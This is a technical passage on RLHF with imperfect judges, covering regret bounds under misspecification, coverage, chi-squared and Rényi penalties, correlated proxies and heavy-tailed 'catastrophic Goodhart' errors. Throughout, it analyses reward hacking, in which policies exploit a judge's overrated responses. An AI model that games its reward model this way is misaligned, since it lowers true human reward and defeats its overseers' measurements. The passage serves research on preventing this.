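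The error is squared because the objective is flat near its optimum, which is also why a judge's bias is squared in the ηε²/2 bound. The term still grows linearly in T because the class makes the same error in every round.

With η = 2, ζ = 0.02 and 10,000 rounds, ηTζ² is 8. For a linear model with 100 features, the corresponding term without a penalty is 2,000. The two numbers measure different kinds of regret, but the absence of a factor of d from the first term still needs an explanation.

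### Does the bound lose a factor of d?

One way to check is to convert the bound into one on reward alone. Suppose there are A possible responses, all equally likely under the reference policy. A policy that always gives the best response has a KL divergence of log A from the reference policy, so the optimal value of the KL-regularized objective is at least the best reward minus log A/η. The expected reward of π_t is at least its value under the same objective, because the penalty is never negative. Hence

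reward regret ≤ Reg(T) + T · log A/η.

The learner may choose any η. If the class error contributes ηTζ² to Reg(T), the best choice is η = √(log A)/ζ, and the linear terms add up to

2ζT√(log A).

This expression does not depend on d, but the lower bound of Lattimore and colleagues grows like √d. With a trillion responses, a million features, and ζ small enough to keep all rewards below 1, the lower bound is about 67ζT in a run that is long but much shorter than a trillion rounds. The converted bound is 10.5ζT times an unknown constant. The gap grows with the number of features, so no fixed constant can remove it. The theorem as stated therefore cannot hold for every reward class and every η.

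The proof in the appendix loses the factor. Two reward functions are compatible if their squared differences over the past data sum to at most λ, and the width of a response is the largest disagreement between two compatible functions. Step 2 of the proof requires λ to be at least of order log(NT/δ′) + Tζ², and the paper sets it to that amount plus d. The paper then asserts that the squared widths sum to at most a constant times d, by a "standard" argument that it doesn't spell out.

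The definitions bound the sum of squared widths by 2λd, not d. The eluder dimension d sums squared disagreements after dividing each by λ plus the squared differences on past data. For compatible functions, that divisor can be anywhere between λ and 2λ, so removing it raises the bound to 2λd.

A small example confirms that the λ is needed. Suppose there is one prompt and one response, and the candidate rewards are finely spaced constants between 0 and 1. After n rounds, the width is √(λ/n), or 1 if n is below λ. With λ = 100 and 10,000 rounds, the squared widths sum to about 560, while the eluder dimension is 4.6.

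With λ of order log(NT/δ′) + Tζ² and β = 1, the rest of the proof goes through and gives

Reg(T) = O(ηd · [log(NT/δ′) + Tζ²]).

(The paper's own choices of β and λ would add further factors, but the proof does not need them.) When ζ = 0, this reduces to the logarithmic bound of Zhao and colleagues. The class error adds ηdTζ² to the bound instead of ηTζ², and the same correction applies to the ηTζ² term that class error adds to judge regret. Converted to reward regret, the corrected term becomes 2ζT√(d log A), which is consistent with the lower bound and exceeds it by only a logarithmic factor. The proof of the paper's bound for tasks with several steps relies on the same assertion about widths.

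The extra factor of d arises because the data limit only the total squared misfit, Tζ², and all of it could fall on one response. If the learner plays a response in 1% of rounds, reward functions compatible with the data can disagree about its reward by √(Tζ²/(T/100)) = 10ζ. With 100 responses played equally often, this holds for each response, so the squared bonus is about 100ζ² in every round.

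The corrected bound can easily be too weak to be useful. With rewards between 0 and 1, an optimistic learner never loses more than 1 per round, so the bound is vacuous once ηdζ² reaches 1. For η = 50 and d = 4,096, this happens at ζ ≈ 0.0022.

A learner can avoid the factor d if the penalty is strong. The argument for greedy sampling in *When Greedy Sampling Explores* (Wang, Hong and Wang) extends to misspecified classes. After t rounds, the fitted reward has a mean squared error of order log(NT)/t + ζ² on the past data. The error under any other Gibbs policy is at most e^(2η) times as large. The loss in a round is at most η/2 times the mean squared error under some Gibbs policy, so the class error adds a loss of order ηe^(2η)Tζ² over the whole run. The table compares the three terms for ζ = 0.01 and d = 100, leaving out constants.

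| Class-error term per round | η = 1 | η = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| ηζ², as stated for MR-KL-UCB | 0.0001 | 0.001 |
| ηdζ², as the proof supports | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| ηe^(2η)ζ², for greedy sampling | 0.0007 | above 1, so no information |

It remains open whether some algorithm achieves ηζ² at moderate values of η, such as 10. That rate conflicts with the lower bound only when the penalty is very weak. In the example with a trillion responses, the conflict would require η to be about 526 when ζ = 0.01.

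All of this assumes numerical rewards. The paper leaves preference feedback to future work, as well as heavy-tailed errors, which can be very large on rare responses. With comparisons, the class error would probably add more regret. A function that misses each reward by up to ζ can miss a reward difference by 2ζ and a preference probability by ζ/2. A learner that receives only comparisons has to convert this probability error back into an error in the reward difference, which can be as large as ζ/(2κ). This is 2.5ζ if rewards differ by at most 1, but about 75ζ if they can differ by 5.

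### When a richer class helps

When the labels are honest, the obvious remedy is a richer class. *Parallelizing Contextual Bandits* includes a simulation in which the true reward is a random neural network that scores strings of 14 binary digits. A linear model with 14 features explains 70% of the variance in this reward, and one with 210 quadratic features explains 87%, which reduces the typical error by about a third. But the number of features, d, is 15 times as large, so if the largest error, ζ, falls in the same proportion, ηdζ² rises by a factor of 6.5. A richer class lowers this term only if the largest error falls faster than 1/√d. The worst-case bound may well exaggerate the problem, since it assumes the most harmful pattern of errors.

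The class error can also shrink while the learner is running. *Mixing Makes Markovian Contexts Cheap for Linear Bandits* (Buyukkalayci, Hanna and Fragouli, 2026) studies a linear bandit whose available actions change at random between rounds. The learner replaces the changing actions with a fixed set of averages estimated from past rounds, and errors in these averages act like class misspecification. It re-estimates the averages in epochs of roughly doubling length, so the error keeps shrinking, and regret stays close to d√T if the available actions change quickly enough. In the KL-regularized case, a class error that falls like 1/√t would add only about ηd · log T to total regret.

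A richer reward class does not correct a biased judge, and may increase human regret. Suppose the reference policy is equally likely to produce each of four responses: long correct, short correct, long wrong and short wrong. People give correct responses a reward of 0.6 and wrong ones 0.4, regardless of length. The judge gives numerical scores equal to these rewards, plus 0.5 for long responses. If the learner's class can represent only correctness, the learner produces long and short responses equally often, so the length bonus averages out and the fitted rewards for correct and wrong responses differ by 0.2, as they do for people. Human regret per round then tends to zero. If we add length to the class, the learner fits the judge perfectly (ζ = 0). With η = 2, it then produces long responses 73% of the time, and human regret is 0.055 per round however much data it collects.

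## What if the judge is accurate only on average?

The bounds on the damage from a biased judge used ε, the judge's largest error on any response. Developers rarely know ε, because nobody can check every response a language model could write. They can instead sample responses, usually from the reference policy, and measure the judge's average error against human judgments. A judge with a small average error may still be badly wrong about responses too rare to appear in the sample, and training can make those responses common.

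### From average error to loss

Let g = r_H − r_J be the judge's error, as before, and let s² be the average of g² over responses from π_ref, once a constant for each prompt is removed. The exact formula for the permanent loss L of the judge-optimal policy π_J contains a negative KL term. Dropping it leaves

L ≤ E_{π_H}[g] − E_{π_J}[g].

Replacing the two averages with their largest possible values gives the linear bound 2ε again. (In the version Shi and colleagues prove, the policy class must also be able to represent the optimal policy for every reward in the learner's class. If it can't, a second term measures how badly the trained policy matches the learned reward.) Keeping the averages lets us use s instead of ε, but they are taken over responses from π_H and π_J, while s is measured on responses from π_ref.

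To get from one to the other, weight each response by how much more often the new policy produces it. The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality then gives, for any policy π,

|E_π[g]| ≤ √(C(π) · s²), where C(π) = E_π[π(a | x) / π_ref(a | x)].

C(π) is the coverage coefficient. Despite the name, a large value means poor coverage. It is 1 for π_ref itself, and 10,000 for a policy that always gives a response that π_ref gives once in 10,000 times. Applying the inequality to both policies yields

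L ≤ (√C(π_H) + √C(π_J)) · s.

If rewards span a range B, C(π_J) can reach almost exp(ηB), because the Gibbs formula gives π_J/π_ref = exp(η · r_J)/Z. It gets close to this limit when π_ref nearly always gives responses with the lowest reward and very rarely gives one with the highest. For B = 1, the limit is 2.7 at η = 1, about 22,000 at η = 10, and 5 × 10²¹ at η = 50.

### A rare response that the judge overrates

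Suppose π_ref gives one particular response with probability 0.0001. People assign it a reward of 0, and the judge assigns it 1. Both assign 0.5 to every other response. The judge's mean squared error is 0.0001, so s = 0.01. A test on 1,000 responses from π_ref has a 90% chance of missing the bad response, and it takes about 30,000 responses to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

The Gibbs policy for the judge's reward multiplies the odds of the bad response by e^(η/2).

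| η | Probability of the bad response under π_J | Loss L | Coverage bound on L |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.016% | 0.00006 | 0.020 |
| 10 | 1.5% | 0.013 | 0.028 |
| 20 | 69% | 0.63 | 0.70 |
| 50 | almost 100% | 0.68 | 1.01 |

The change is abrupt. The bad response becomes as likely as all others combined at η = 2 · log(10,000), or about 18.4. The penalty weights reported for InstructGPT correspond to a weaker penalty than this. At η = 20, the untrained reference policy loses only 0.00005 by human standards, so training on this judge makes a nearly perfect policy much worse.

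At η = 10, the coverage bound is about twice the true loss, whereas the worst-case bound 2ε equals 1. At η = 20, the two bounds are close because the policy now mostly produces the one response that the judge gets wrong.

Underrating a rare response causes a smaller loss at this η. If people give it a reward of 1 and the judge gives it 0, π_H produces it 69% of the time at η = 20 and π_J almost never does. The loss is still only 0.058, because KL(π_J ‖ π_H) gives little weight to responses that π_J rarely produces.

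### How small does the average error have to be?

*The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2024) proves that a sufficiently low average error in the learned reward guarantees low regret. But for any fixed average error, however small, there are data distributions under which a learned reward with that error leads to a policy with high regret. The paper also shows that similar problems persist when a penalty keeps the policy near a reference policy, as in RLHF.

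The two halves are consistent because one fixes the reference policy and the other fixes s. Suppose first that there is no penalty, and let p be the probability of the rarest response under π_ref. A response with error g contributes at least p · g² to the mean squared error, so the error on any response is at most s/√p, and the linear bound limits the loss to 2s/√p. For a given reference policy, a small enough positive s therefore keeps the loss small. If instead s is fixed and the reference policy can be anything, a bad response with probability s² is enough to cause a large loss, because an unpenalized policy always gives the response that the judge ranks highest.

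The reassuring half is of little practical use for text. A 100-token response in which each token has probability one half has a probability of about 8 × 10⁻³¹, so guaranteeing a loss below 0.1 would require s to be below 4 × 10⁻¹⁷.

A KL penalty improves matters if both rewards stay within a range B. The integral formula for L contains the variance of g under policies between π_J and π_H. Each of these is a Gibbs policy, so its variance is at most exp(ηB) · s², and

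L ≤ η · exp(ηB) · s²/2.

The bound no longer depends on the probability of the rarest response. With B = 1, a loss below 0.1 requires s to be below 0.27 at η = 1, which a decent judge might achieve. At η = 10 it requires s below about 0.001, and at η = 50 below 9 × 10⁻¹³. The exponential dependence on η is also real. At η = 50, a response that has probability 1.4 × 10⁻¹¹ under π_ref, and that people and the judge rate as in the example, has probability one half under π_J.

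Without a limit on the judge's rewards, even a strong penalty gives no guarantee. If the judge's only error is to overrate by 100 points a response that π_ref gives with probability 10⁻⁸, the mean squared error is just 0.0001. But at η = 1 that error multiplies the response's odds by e^100, so π_J almost always gives it.

A later result shows how much of this any algorithm could avoid. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, consider a fixed reward model whose mean squared error under π_ref is s². The algorithm may draw as many responses from π_ref as it likes and see their scores and probabilities, but it never sees the true reward. For any C of at least 16, up to the largest value that π_ref allows, they construct a true reward, a reward model and a comparison policy with coverage coefficient at most C such that the algorithm falls short of that policy by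 at least

¼ · √(C · s²)

in expected true reward. With s = 0.01 and C = 10,000, that is 0.25. So with only an average-case guarantee on the judge, nobody can promise to find the good responses that the reference policy almost never gives. One can at best hope to match policies that π_ref covers well, and it turns out that the usual KL penalty does not achieve even that.

### Penalizing the coverage coefficient directly

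Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, propose a penalty based on the chi-squared divergence, χ²(π ‖ π_ref) = C(π) − 1. The idea is to charge the policy for the quantity that determines how far an average error can spread. With a penalty of χ²/(2η) in place of KL/η, the optimal policy for the judge's reward is

π(a | x) = π_ref(a | x) · max(0, η · (r_J(x, a) − λ(x))),

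where λ(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. The ratio to π_ref now grows linearly with the reward instead of exponentially. Its largest value is of order 1 + ηB, compared with exp(ηB) for KL. With η = 20 and B = 1, that means about 21 instead of 485 million. (Their training method, χPO, keeps a KL term as well, because this lets it train the policy directly on comparisons with a small change to the loss used by DPO.)

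A stronger KL penalty also keeps the bad response rare, so a fair comparison has to include something worth learning. Suppose people and the judge both assign a reward of 0.6 to half of the reference policy's ordinary responses and 0.5 to the other half. The bad response is as before. The table gives the average human reward without subtracting the KL penalty, since the methods use different penalties. It also includes best-of-N sampling, which draws N responses from π_ref and returns the one with the highest judge reward.

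| Policy | Probability of the bad response | Average human reward |
|---|---|---|
| π_ref | 0.01% | 0.550 |
| KL, η = 10 | 0.8% | 0.569 |
| KL, η = 20 | 34% | 0.386 |
| KL, η = 30 | 97% | 0.019 |
| Chi-squared, η = 20 | 0.1% | 0.599 |
| Best of 10 | 0.1% | 0.599 |
| Best of 10,000 | 63% | 0.221 |

No value of η takes the KL-regularized policy above 0.569. The policy reliably favors 0.6 over 0.5 only when the penalty is weak, and with a penalty that weak it already puts most of its probability on the bad response. The chi-squared policy gets almost all of the available gain.

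The example in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* works much the same way, except that the error comes from missing data. An offline dataset has n comparisons of responses drawn from π_ref, and two responses each have probability 1/(2n) under π_ref. One is excellent and the other terrible, but with constant probability neither appears in the data, so the fitted reward may rank the terrible one higher. A KL-regularized policy with η of at least 2 · log n then does worse than a safe, common response by an amount that does not shrink with n. With a stronger penalty, the policy stays too close to π_ref. The chi-squared version comes within about 1/√n of the safe response.

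The difference shows up in the coverage that each method's guarantee needs. For a chi-squared penalty and any comparison policy π\*, the shortfall in expected true reward is, up to constants, at most

√(C(π\*) · s²) + C(π\*)/η + η · s².

The second term is large when the penalty is too strong, and the third is large when it is too weak. Setting η = √C(π\*)/s balances them and gives a total of order √(C(π\*) · s²), which matches the lower bound. Only the comparison policy has to be well covered. For KL-regularized methods such as DPO, the known guarantees depend on the worst-covered policy that training might produce, because an error in the reward could lead training to that policy. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* notes that for some problems no choice of η gives the KL-regularized policy the better of these guarantees.

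These bounds compare expected reward and assume a true reward exists. General preferences may not have one, and Huang and colleagues prove that in this setting, coverage of the comparison policy alone is not enough for any method.

The chi-squared penalty can also suppress good responses that are rare. Suppose the judge is right and people also give the rare response a reward of 1. At η = 20, the chi-squared policy still produces it only 0.1% of the time, whereas the KL-regularized policy produces it 34% of the time. A developer who trains a model to find answers it would hardly ever have given otherwise may not want this. By the lower bound, though, an average error measured on π_ref is not enough to determine whether the judge is right about the rare response.

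Best-of-N has only one setting, N, which controls both how hard the method searches and how far it strays from the model it samples from. In the example, N = 10 is about as good as the chi-squared policy. For larger N the guarantee contains a term √(N · s²), and Huang and colleagues prove that the loss grows that fast on some problems. They also tested best-of-N on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, using an existing reward model to pick the answer. Accuracy first rose with N and then fell, while their chi-squared method, which also samples from a fixed model, did not deteriorate as they drew more samples. However, this test measured correct answers to mathematics problems, which are a much cleaner target than human preferences.

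### When the judge only correlates with people

A developer may know only that the judge's scores correlate with human ratings, not how large the error is in reward points. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) start from this case in *Correlated Proxies*. They call a reward a correlated proxy if its correlation ρ with the true reward is positive when measured on the reference policy's behavior. They define reward hacking as what happens when a policy optimized for such a proxy has lower true reward than the reference policy. This threshold is sensible because a developer whose trained policy falls below it would have done better not to train.

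The judge in the last table has a correlation of 0.98 with human judgments, but the KL-regularized policy at η = 20 still shows reward hacking.

Their lower bound follows from Cauchy-Schwarz once more. Rescale both rewards to have mean 0 and variance 1 under π_ref. The judge's reward is then ρ times the human reward plus √(1 − ρ²) times a part that is uncorrelated with it. Under another policy π, the average of this uncorrelated part is at most √χ²(π ‖ π_ref). Let Δ_J and Δ_H be the improvements of π over π_ref by the judge's and by people's standards, in standard deviations. Then

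Δ_H ≥ (Δ_J − √((1 − ρ²) · χ²(π ‖ π_ref))) / ρ.

In the example, the judge rates the KL-regularized policy at η = 20 as 3.6 standard deviations better than π_ref. The policy is actually 3.27 worse for people, and the bound guarantees only that it is no more than 3.30 worse. The chi-squared policy is 0.98 better for people, and the bound guarantees an improvement of at least 0.82.

Laidlaw and colleagues tested penalties in four simulated control problems and one RLHF task, where a large reward model stood in for people and a smaller one served as the judge. In the RLHF task, the median true reward was 16.37 for the reference policy and 9.16 after training without a penalty. Both penalties prevented this drop at their best settings, with median rewards of 16.81 for KL and 16.94 for chi-squared. This difference is small next to the standard deviation of 0.27 across the five KL runs, so the evidence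 that chi-squared is better for language models is weak. Chi-squared was more consistent across runs, with a standard deviation of 0.07.

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, criticize the method for guarding only weakly against the worst reward that fits a given correlation. They solve for that worst reward exactly, which gives

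Δ_H ≥ ρ · Δ_J − √(1 − ρ²) · √(χ²(π ‖ π_ref) − Δ_J²).

This is the best possible guarantee for someone who knows only ρ. In the example, it equals the true change for every policy because the human reward happens to be the worst case. For the chi-squared policy, the guaranteed improvement rises from 0.82 to 0.98.

But the newer bound does not certify any additional policies, because both bounds are positive under the same condition, Δ_J > √((1 − ρ²) · χ²). This condition is demanding. If the judge's scores are normally distributed under π_ref and the policy is a Gibbs policy, the condition holds only for improvements in the judge's score of up to 1.65 standard deviations when ρ = 0.9, and up to 0.58 when ρ = 0.4.

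In experiments on the same five tasks, Liu and colleagues found that policies trained on their bound had better worst-case reward than the earlier method's policies and were competitive on true reward. The first finding is not too surprising, since they trained for worst-case reward. For RLHF they chose ρ = 0.4 from several values because it gave the best worst-case result, and they say there is no principled way to pick ρ. They also found that the earlier method's policies still visited situations that the reference policy never reaches. The earlier method estimated the ratio π/π_ref with a network that had not trained for long enough, and longer training reduced the problem substantially.

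### What online training changes

All these results take the reward as given, or learn it from data collected in advance. An online learner can query the oracle about whatever its policy currently produces. To see what this achieves, split the error of the learned reward r_t into two parts:

r_H − r_t = (r_H − r_J) + (r_J − r_t).

The second part is the learner's estimation error. When the policy starts to favor a response because r_t overrates it, the response appears in new comparisons, the judge's labels contradict the estimate, and the next fit corrects the error. In the example with two rare responses, a few labels for each would show which is good. Huang and colleagues cite several experiments in which online feedback reduced the harm from optimizing a learned reward too hard. Shi and colleagues prove that online sampling can help even when the reward class is too small to contain the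 true reward. In one of their problems, online DPO beats ordinary RLHF with an equally limited class because online DPO can fit the reward on the responses that its current policy produces.

In both cases the oracle answers according to the true reward. If a biased judge answers instead, new labels do not reduce the first part of the error. In the example with one bad response, the judge picks that response over an ordinary one 62% of the time, while people would pick it 38% of the time. Laidlaw and colleagues make the same distinction between the two parts of the error when they contrast their problem with offline reinforcement learning, where the difficulty is a lack of data rather than a wrong reward.

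Online training can even do more harm than offline training with the same judge. An offline learner's 1,000 responses from π_ref probably don't include the bad response. If its reward model treats unfamiliar responses like ordinary ones, it predicts a reward of about 0.5 for the bad response, and the learner stays close to the human optimum. An online learner will eventually sample the bad response and learn that the judge prefers it. An optimistic learner may do so sooner, because it seeks out rarely tried responses, and nobody tends to have checked the judge on those.

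Online training does make it easier to find responses that the judge overrates, because people can check samples from the current policy. At η = 20, the bad response makes up 69% of what π_J produces, so people who compare a modest sample of its responses will notice it, while a test on π_ref would need tens of thousands. These checks won't find a response that people would love but the judge dislikes, because it never shows up in samples from a policy trained on that judge, however long training goes on.

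## Does limiting KL divergence bound the loss when judge errors can be very large?

The last section's guarantees for the KL-regularized policy needed both rewards to stay within a range B. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) points out that most reward models end in a linear layer, whose output can be any number. Developers still rely on KL divergence to contain the judge's errors, and they can limit the divergence in two ways.

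A KL penalty subtracts KL/η from the expected reward, as in every objective so far. A KL budget maximizes expected reward while keeping KL(π ‖ π_ref) at or below K nats. On well-behaved problems both give a Gibbs policy, and each budget matches some η. When the judge makes a huge error, a budget still limits the KL divergence to K nats, but a penalty lets it grow as long as the added reward exceeds the added penalty. Since π_J does at least as well as π_ref on the judge's penalized objective, its KL divergence from π_ref is at most ηB, which is no limit if B is infinite. Some implementations combine the two by adjusting the penalty during training to hold the KL divergence near a target.

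### Light-tailed errors

Let h = r_J − r_H be the amount by which the judge overrates a response. The error h is sub-Gaussian with scale s under π_ref if, for every λ,

log E_ref[exp(λ(h − E_ref[h]))] ≤ λ²s²/2.

For a normally distributed error, s is the standard deviation. An error that always lies between −ε and ε satisfies the condition with s = ε.

Let π_λ be proportional to π_ref · exp(λh), with λ > 0. The algebra behind the Gibbs identity gives

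KL(π ‖ π_λ) = KL(π ‖ π_ref) − λ · E_π[h] + log E_ref[exp(λh)].

The left side is never negative. For any policy within K nats of π_ref, it follows that

E_π[h] − E_ref[h] ≤ K/λ + λs²/2,

and the best choice, λ = √(2K)/s, turns the right side into s√(2K). The same argument applied to −h covers underrating.

With s = 1 and K = 10, the policy's average error can be at most 4.5 reward points above the reference policy's, however it is trained. So if the judge's average score has risen by 6.3, people's average reward has risen by at least 1.8. The bound is exact when the error is normally distributed and the policy selects on the error alone. The error usually rises less in a policy trained on the judge, because the policy also selects on what people like. For example, if r_H and h are independent and normal with standard deviation 1, the policy with the highest average judge score at 10 nats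 gains 6.3 points on that score, and half of this gain is in people's reward.

A KL limit of ten nats is loose. It allows a policy to always give a response that the reference policy gives only once in 22,000 times. It also allows picking the best of about 60,000 responses, since by Mroueh's bound the KL divergence of best-of-N is at most log N − (N − 1)/N.

The budget also limits the loss relative to the best policy it allows. That policy and the one the judge rates highest can each shift the average error by at most s√(2K), so the judge's choice falls short by at most 2s√(2K) in human reward. For rewards between 0 and R_max, Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, use the earlier Pinsker bound, which here is R_max · √(K/2). When K is above 2 nats, this exceeds R_max, so the reward range alone gives a tighter bound.

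### Heavy-tailed errors

A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding t falls more slowly than exp(−at) for every a > 0. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove that a KL budget fails if the judge's reward has a heavy tail and a finite mean under π_ref, because there are then policies with an arbitrarily high average judge reward and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from π_ref.

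Suppose the judge overrates a response by more than t with probability t^(−2), for t ≥ 1. The average error under π_ref is 2. Now take the responses with an error above 1,000, which the reference policy gives once in a million times, and raise their total probability to 1%, leaving their relative frequencies alone. This raises the average error by at least about 10 (in fact by about 20, since errors above 1,000 average 2,000). The cost is

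0.01 · log(0.01/0.000001) + 0.99 · log(0.99/0.999999) ≈ 0.08 nats.

With the threshold raised to 1,000,000, the same gain requires less KL divergence, about 0.0002 nats, and only 0.001% of the probability.

Putting a probability of about c/t on values of h above t raises the average by c and requires a KL divergence of at most about (c/t) · log(1/P(h > t)). For a heavy tail and any a > 0, log(1/P(h > t)) is below a·t once t is large enough, so the divergence is below a·c. Since a can be arbitrarily small, the divergence tends to zero as t grows. The table shows how sharply this differs from lighter tails.

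| Judge's error under π_ref | KL needed to raise the average error by 10 |
|---|---|
| Normal, standard deviation 1 | 50 nats |
| Exponential, mean 1 | 7.6 nats |
| Probability t^(−2) of exceeding t | as little as one likes |

Applying this to a language model takes one more step because the model chooses tokens rather than whole responses. Kwa and colleagues multiply the probability of each complete response by a factor that depends only on its reward, then derive the next-token probabilities that produce this distribution. The KL divergences at each token add up to the divergence between whole responses, so their total is just as small.

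Limiting a different divergence can work where limiting KL fails. In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) limit the Rényi divergence of order α > 1, which at order 2 is the logarithm of the coverage coefficient. In the example, that coefficient is about 101 at both thresholds, so moving the threshold further out does not reduce the divergence. They prove that such a limit bounds the gain in judge reward for tails of the form exp(−t^θ), which are heavy if θ < 1. A power-law tail like t^(−2) is heavier still and falls outside their theorem. Bounding the gain for that tail requires an order above 2, so a chi-squared limit, which corresponds to order 2, narrowly fails.

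### What happens to human reward

The policies in this construction are useless rather than harmful. If human reward lies between 0 and 1, moving 1% of the probability changes the average human reward by at most 0.01, while the gain measured by the judge is 20 points. Kwa and colleagues use the term "catastrophic Goodhart" for this outcome, in which the judge's reward goes to infinity while people get nothing more than the reference policy already gave them. The name refers to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

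If human reward r_H is sub-Gaussian with scale s_H, any policy within a KL budget K of π_ref has expected human reward at most s_H√(2K) below that of π_ref, however large the judge's errors are. This bound doesn't depend on the judge, so it would hold even if the judge answered at random. But when the judge's errors are heavy-tailed, a higher judge reward no longer guarantees an improvement in human reward.

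The theorem shows that such policies exist, but it doesn't show that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues still think that training under a fixed KL budget would probably end up near the reference policy's level of human reward. Once a policy has found responses with extreme errors, it can use its KL budget to produce them more often or to improve its ordinary answers. In the example, when the extreme responses have a frequency of 1%, using more KL on them would raise judge reward by about 217 points per nat. If human reward is normal with standard deviation 1, using that KL on quality would add about 0.22 points per nat at K = 10, so an optimizer that follows the judge will give up quality.

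If KL divergence is penalized rather than capped, the objective has no maximum. E_ref[exp(η · r_J)] is infinite for every η, so the Gibbs policy π_J does not exist and judge regret is undefined. Kwa and colleagues expect judge reward and KL divergence to grow together, possibly along with human reward. Strictly, this cannot happen in a model with a finite vocabulary and a length limit, because a finite set of responses has a largest error. Kwa and colleagues treat a reward as heavy-tailed in practice if a heavy-tailed distribution fits it well and its largest values are extreme enough.

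### Why light tails are not enough

Kwa and colleagues also prove that the average human reward of π_J goes to infinity as the penalty weakens if human reward has no upper limit, the judge's error is independent of human reward, and both are light-tailed.

The Gibbs weight exp(η · r_J) is the product of exp(η · r_H) and exp(ηh). Because r_H and h are independent, the weight acts on them separately, and human reward has the same distribution under π_J as under π_H. The judge's errors only increase the KL penalty, by ηs²/2 per round for a normal error with standard deviation s. This is the familiar quadratic bound with s in place of ε. The argument requires π_J to exist. Kwa and colleagues count exponential tails as light, but with an exponential error of mean 1 there is no optimal policy once η reaches 1, so the limit requires tails thinner than every exponential.

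Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, find that the result for best-of-N also depends on the tails of the errors, again assuming independent errors but with bounded human reward. As N grows, normal errors let the average human reward rise to its maximum, while heavy-tailed errors eventually bring it back to the level of a random response. With Laplace errors, whose tails are exponential, it levels off at the average human reward of the Gibbs policy π_H with η = 1/b, where b is the scale of the error. For example, if half of all responses are right and b = 0.5, the probability that best-of-N picks a right response never exceeds 88%.

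In practice, the judge's error probably depends on the quality of the response. A reward model is trained on comparisons of fairly ordinary text, so it is likely to be most erratic on strange responses, which are often bad. Suppose half of the reference policy's responses are right (human reward 1) and half are wrong (human reward 0). The judge's errors are normal with mean zero, but their standard deviation is 1 for right answers and 2 for wrong ones. At η = 0.5, π_J gives a right answer 53% of the time. At η = 2, it does so 2% of the time, because nearly all the highest scores belong to wrong answers. Gui and colleagues prove a similar reversal for best-of-N. They also report a simulation in which the judge had a ranking accuracy of 83%, but drawing more samples still made the selected response worse.

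Kwa and colleagues give a counterexample in which the judge's error averages zero at every level of human reward. Human reward is normal with standard deviation 1. The judge's error has variance 4 when human reward is between −1 and 1, and is zero otherwise. Selecting ever more strongly on the judge's score then raises the average human reward only to 1. (They give the limit as 0, but within that interval, responses with high scores still tend to be better.) At η = 3, π_J has an average human reward of 0.63, compared with 3 for π_H.

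They also cite earlier experiments as evidence of dependence. In those experiments, optimizing small reward models too hard lowered the true reward. Light tails and independence together would rule out such a decline, and the reward models they tested themselves appear light-tailed. However, heavier tails in the earlier experiments' reward models could also explain the decline, as they acknowledge.

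### How heavy are the tails of actual reward models?

Kwa and colleagues scored 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens with each of two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and an OpenAssistant model built on Pythia 1.4B. They also used Starling to score 16,000 sequences of up to 133 tokens generated by Llama 7B-chat. The Pythia model's scores on random tokens and Starling's scores on Llama's text both looked roughly normal. Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous. They included one outlier and more extreme values than a normal distribution would produce, but a standard tail estimate was consistent with a light tail. The results on Llama's text are the better guide, since random tokens aren't used as a reference policy in practice.

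This evidence concerns the judge's reward, while the theorems concern the judge's error. Inferring light-tailed error from light-tailed reward is reasonable, because human reward would have to cancel a heavy-tailed error almost exactly to leave the judge's reward light-tailed. The sample size is a bigger problem. Within a KL budget of 10 nats, a policy can learn to always give a response that the reference policy gives once in 22,000 times, and 16,000 samples have only about an even chance of containing that response.

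Gui and colleagues show that no finite sample can settle the question. They simulated Student-t errors, which are heavy-tailed for any number of degrees of freedom. With 2.5 to 6 degrees of freedom, best-of-N started getting worse well before N = 512, but with 30 it was still improving at 512, although the theory implies that it must eventually decline. They also tested 13 learned reward models on five tasks with checkable answers, using 32 responses per prompt. In 6 of the 65 model-task combinations, all in code generation, responses in the top eighth of scores were right less often than the average response. This supports the view that bad tails are uncommon, at least in the range that 32 samples can reach.

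*Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) estimated reward tails separately for 500 prompts, with 1,024 responses each, and found that they ranged from light to heavy. This doesn't contradict the other results, because the paper first scales rewards to lie between 0 and 1. A heavy tail on that scale means that many responses score close to the maximum, and it can't reveal an error of 1,000 points.

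Zhang and colleagues agree that common open reward models look light-tailed on ordinary prompts, so they made the tails heavy by raising a small reward model's scores to the 6th, 8th or 10th power while keeping the sign. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on these scores and evaluated it with a stronger reward model. The score from the stronger reward model rose and then collapsed under a KL penalty, but usually rose and leveled off under Rényi penalties of order 2 to 10. The comparison probably overstates the role of tails, because the 8th power turns a score of 3 into 6,561, which makes an unchanged penalty much weaker relative to the reward, and a Rényi penalty of order above 1 is always at least as large as a KL penalty with the same weight.

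### Bounded rewards and clipping

Many of the regret theorems, such as the one in *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification*, assume that rewards lie between 0 and 1, which rules out infinite errors and ensures that π_J exists. Learning from comparisons also limits the effect of very large errors. A judge that rates one response 1,000 points above another picks it essentially every time, but it would do nearly the same with a 10-point lead. A learner whose class has a range of 10 can therefore fit the labels almost perfectly without learning about the other 990 points. Heavy-tailed errors are more dangerous when the policy trains directly on the judge's numerical scores.

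In that case the developer can clip the scores, replacing any score above a cap with the cap. The next example uses the earlier t^(−2) tail with η = 0.02. It assumes people are indifferent among all responses, so any reward the policy gains is error.

| Cap on the judge's reward | Share at the cap under π_ref | Share at the cap under π_J | Average clipped error under π_J | KL(π_J ‖ π_ref) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
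| 200 | 0.0025% | 0.13% | 2.6 | 0.008 nats |
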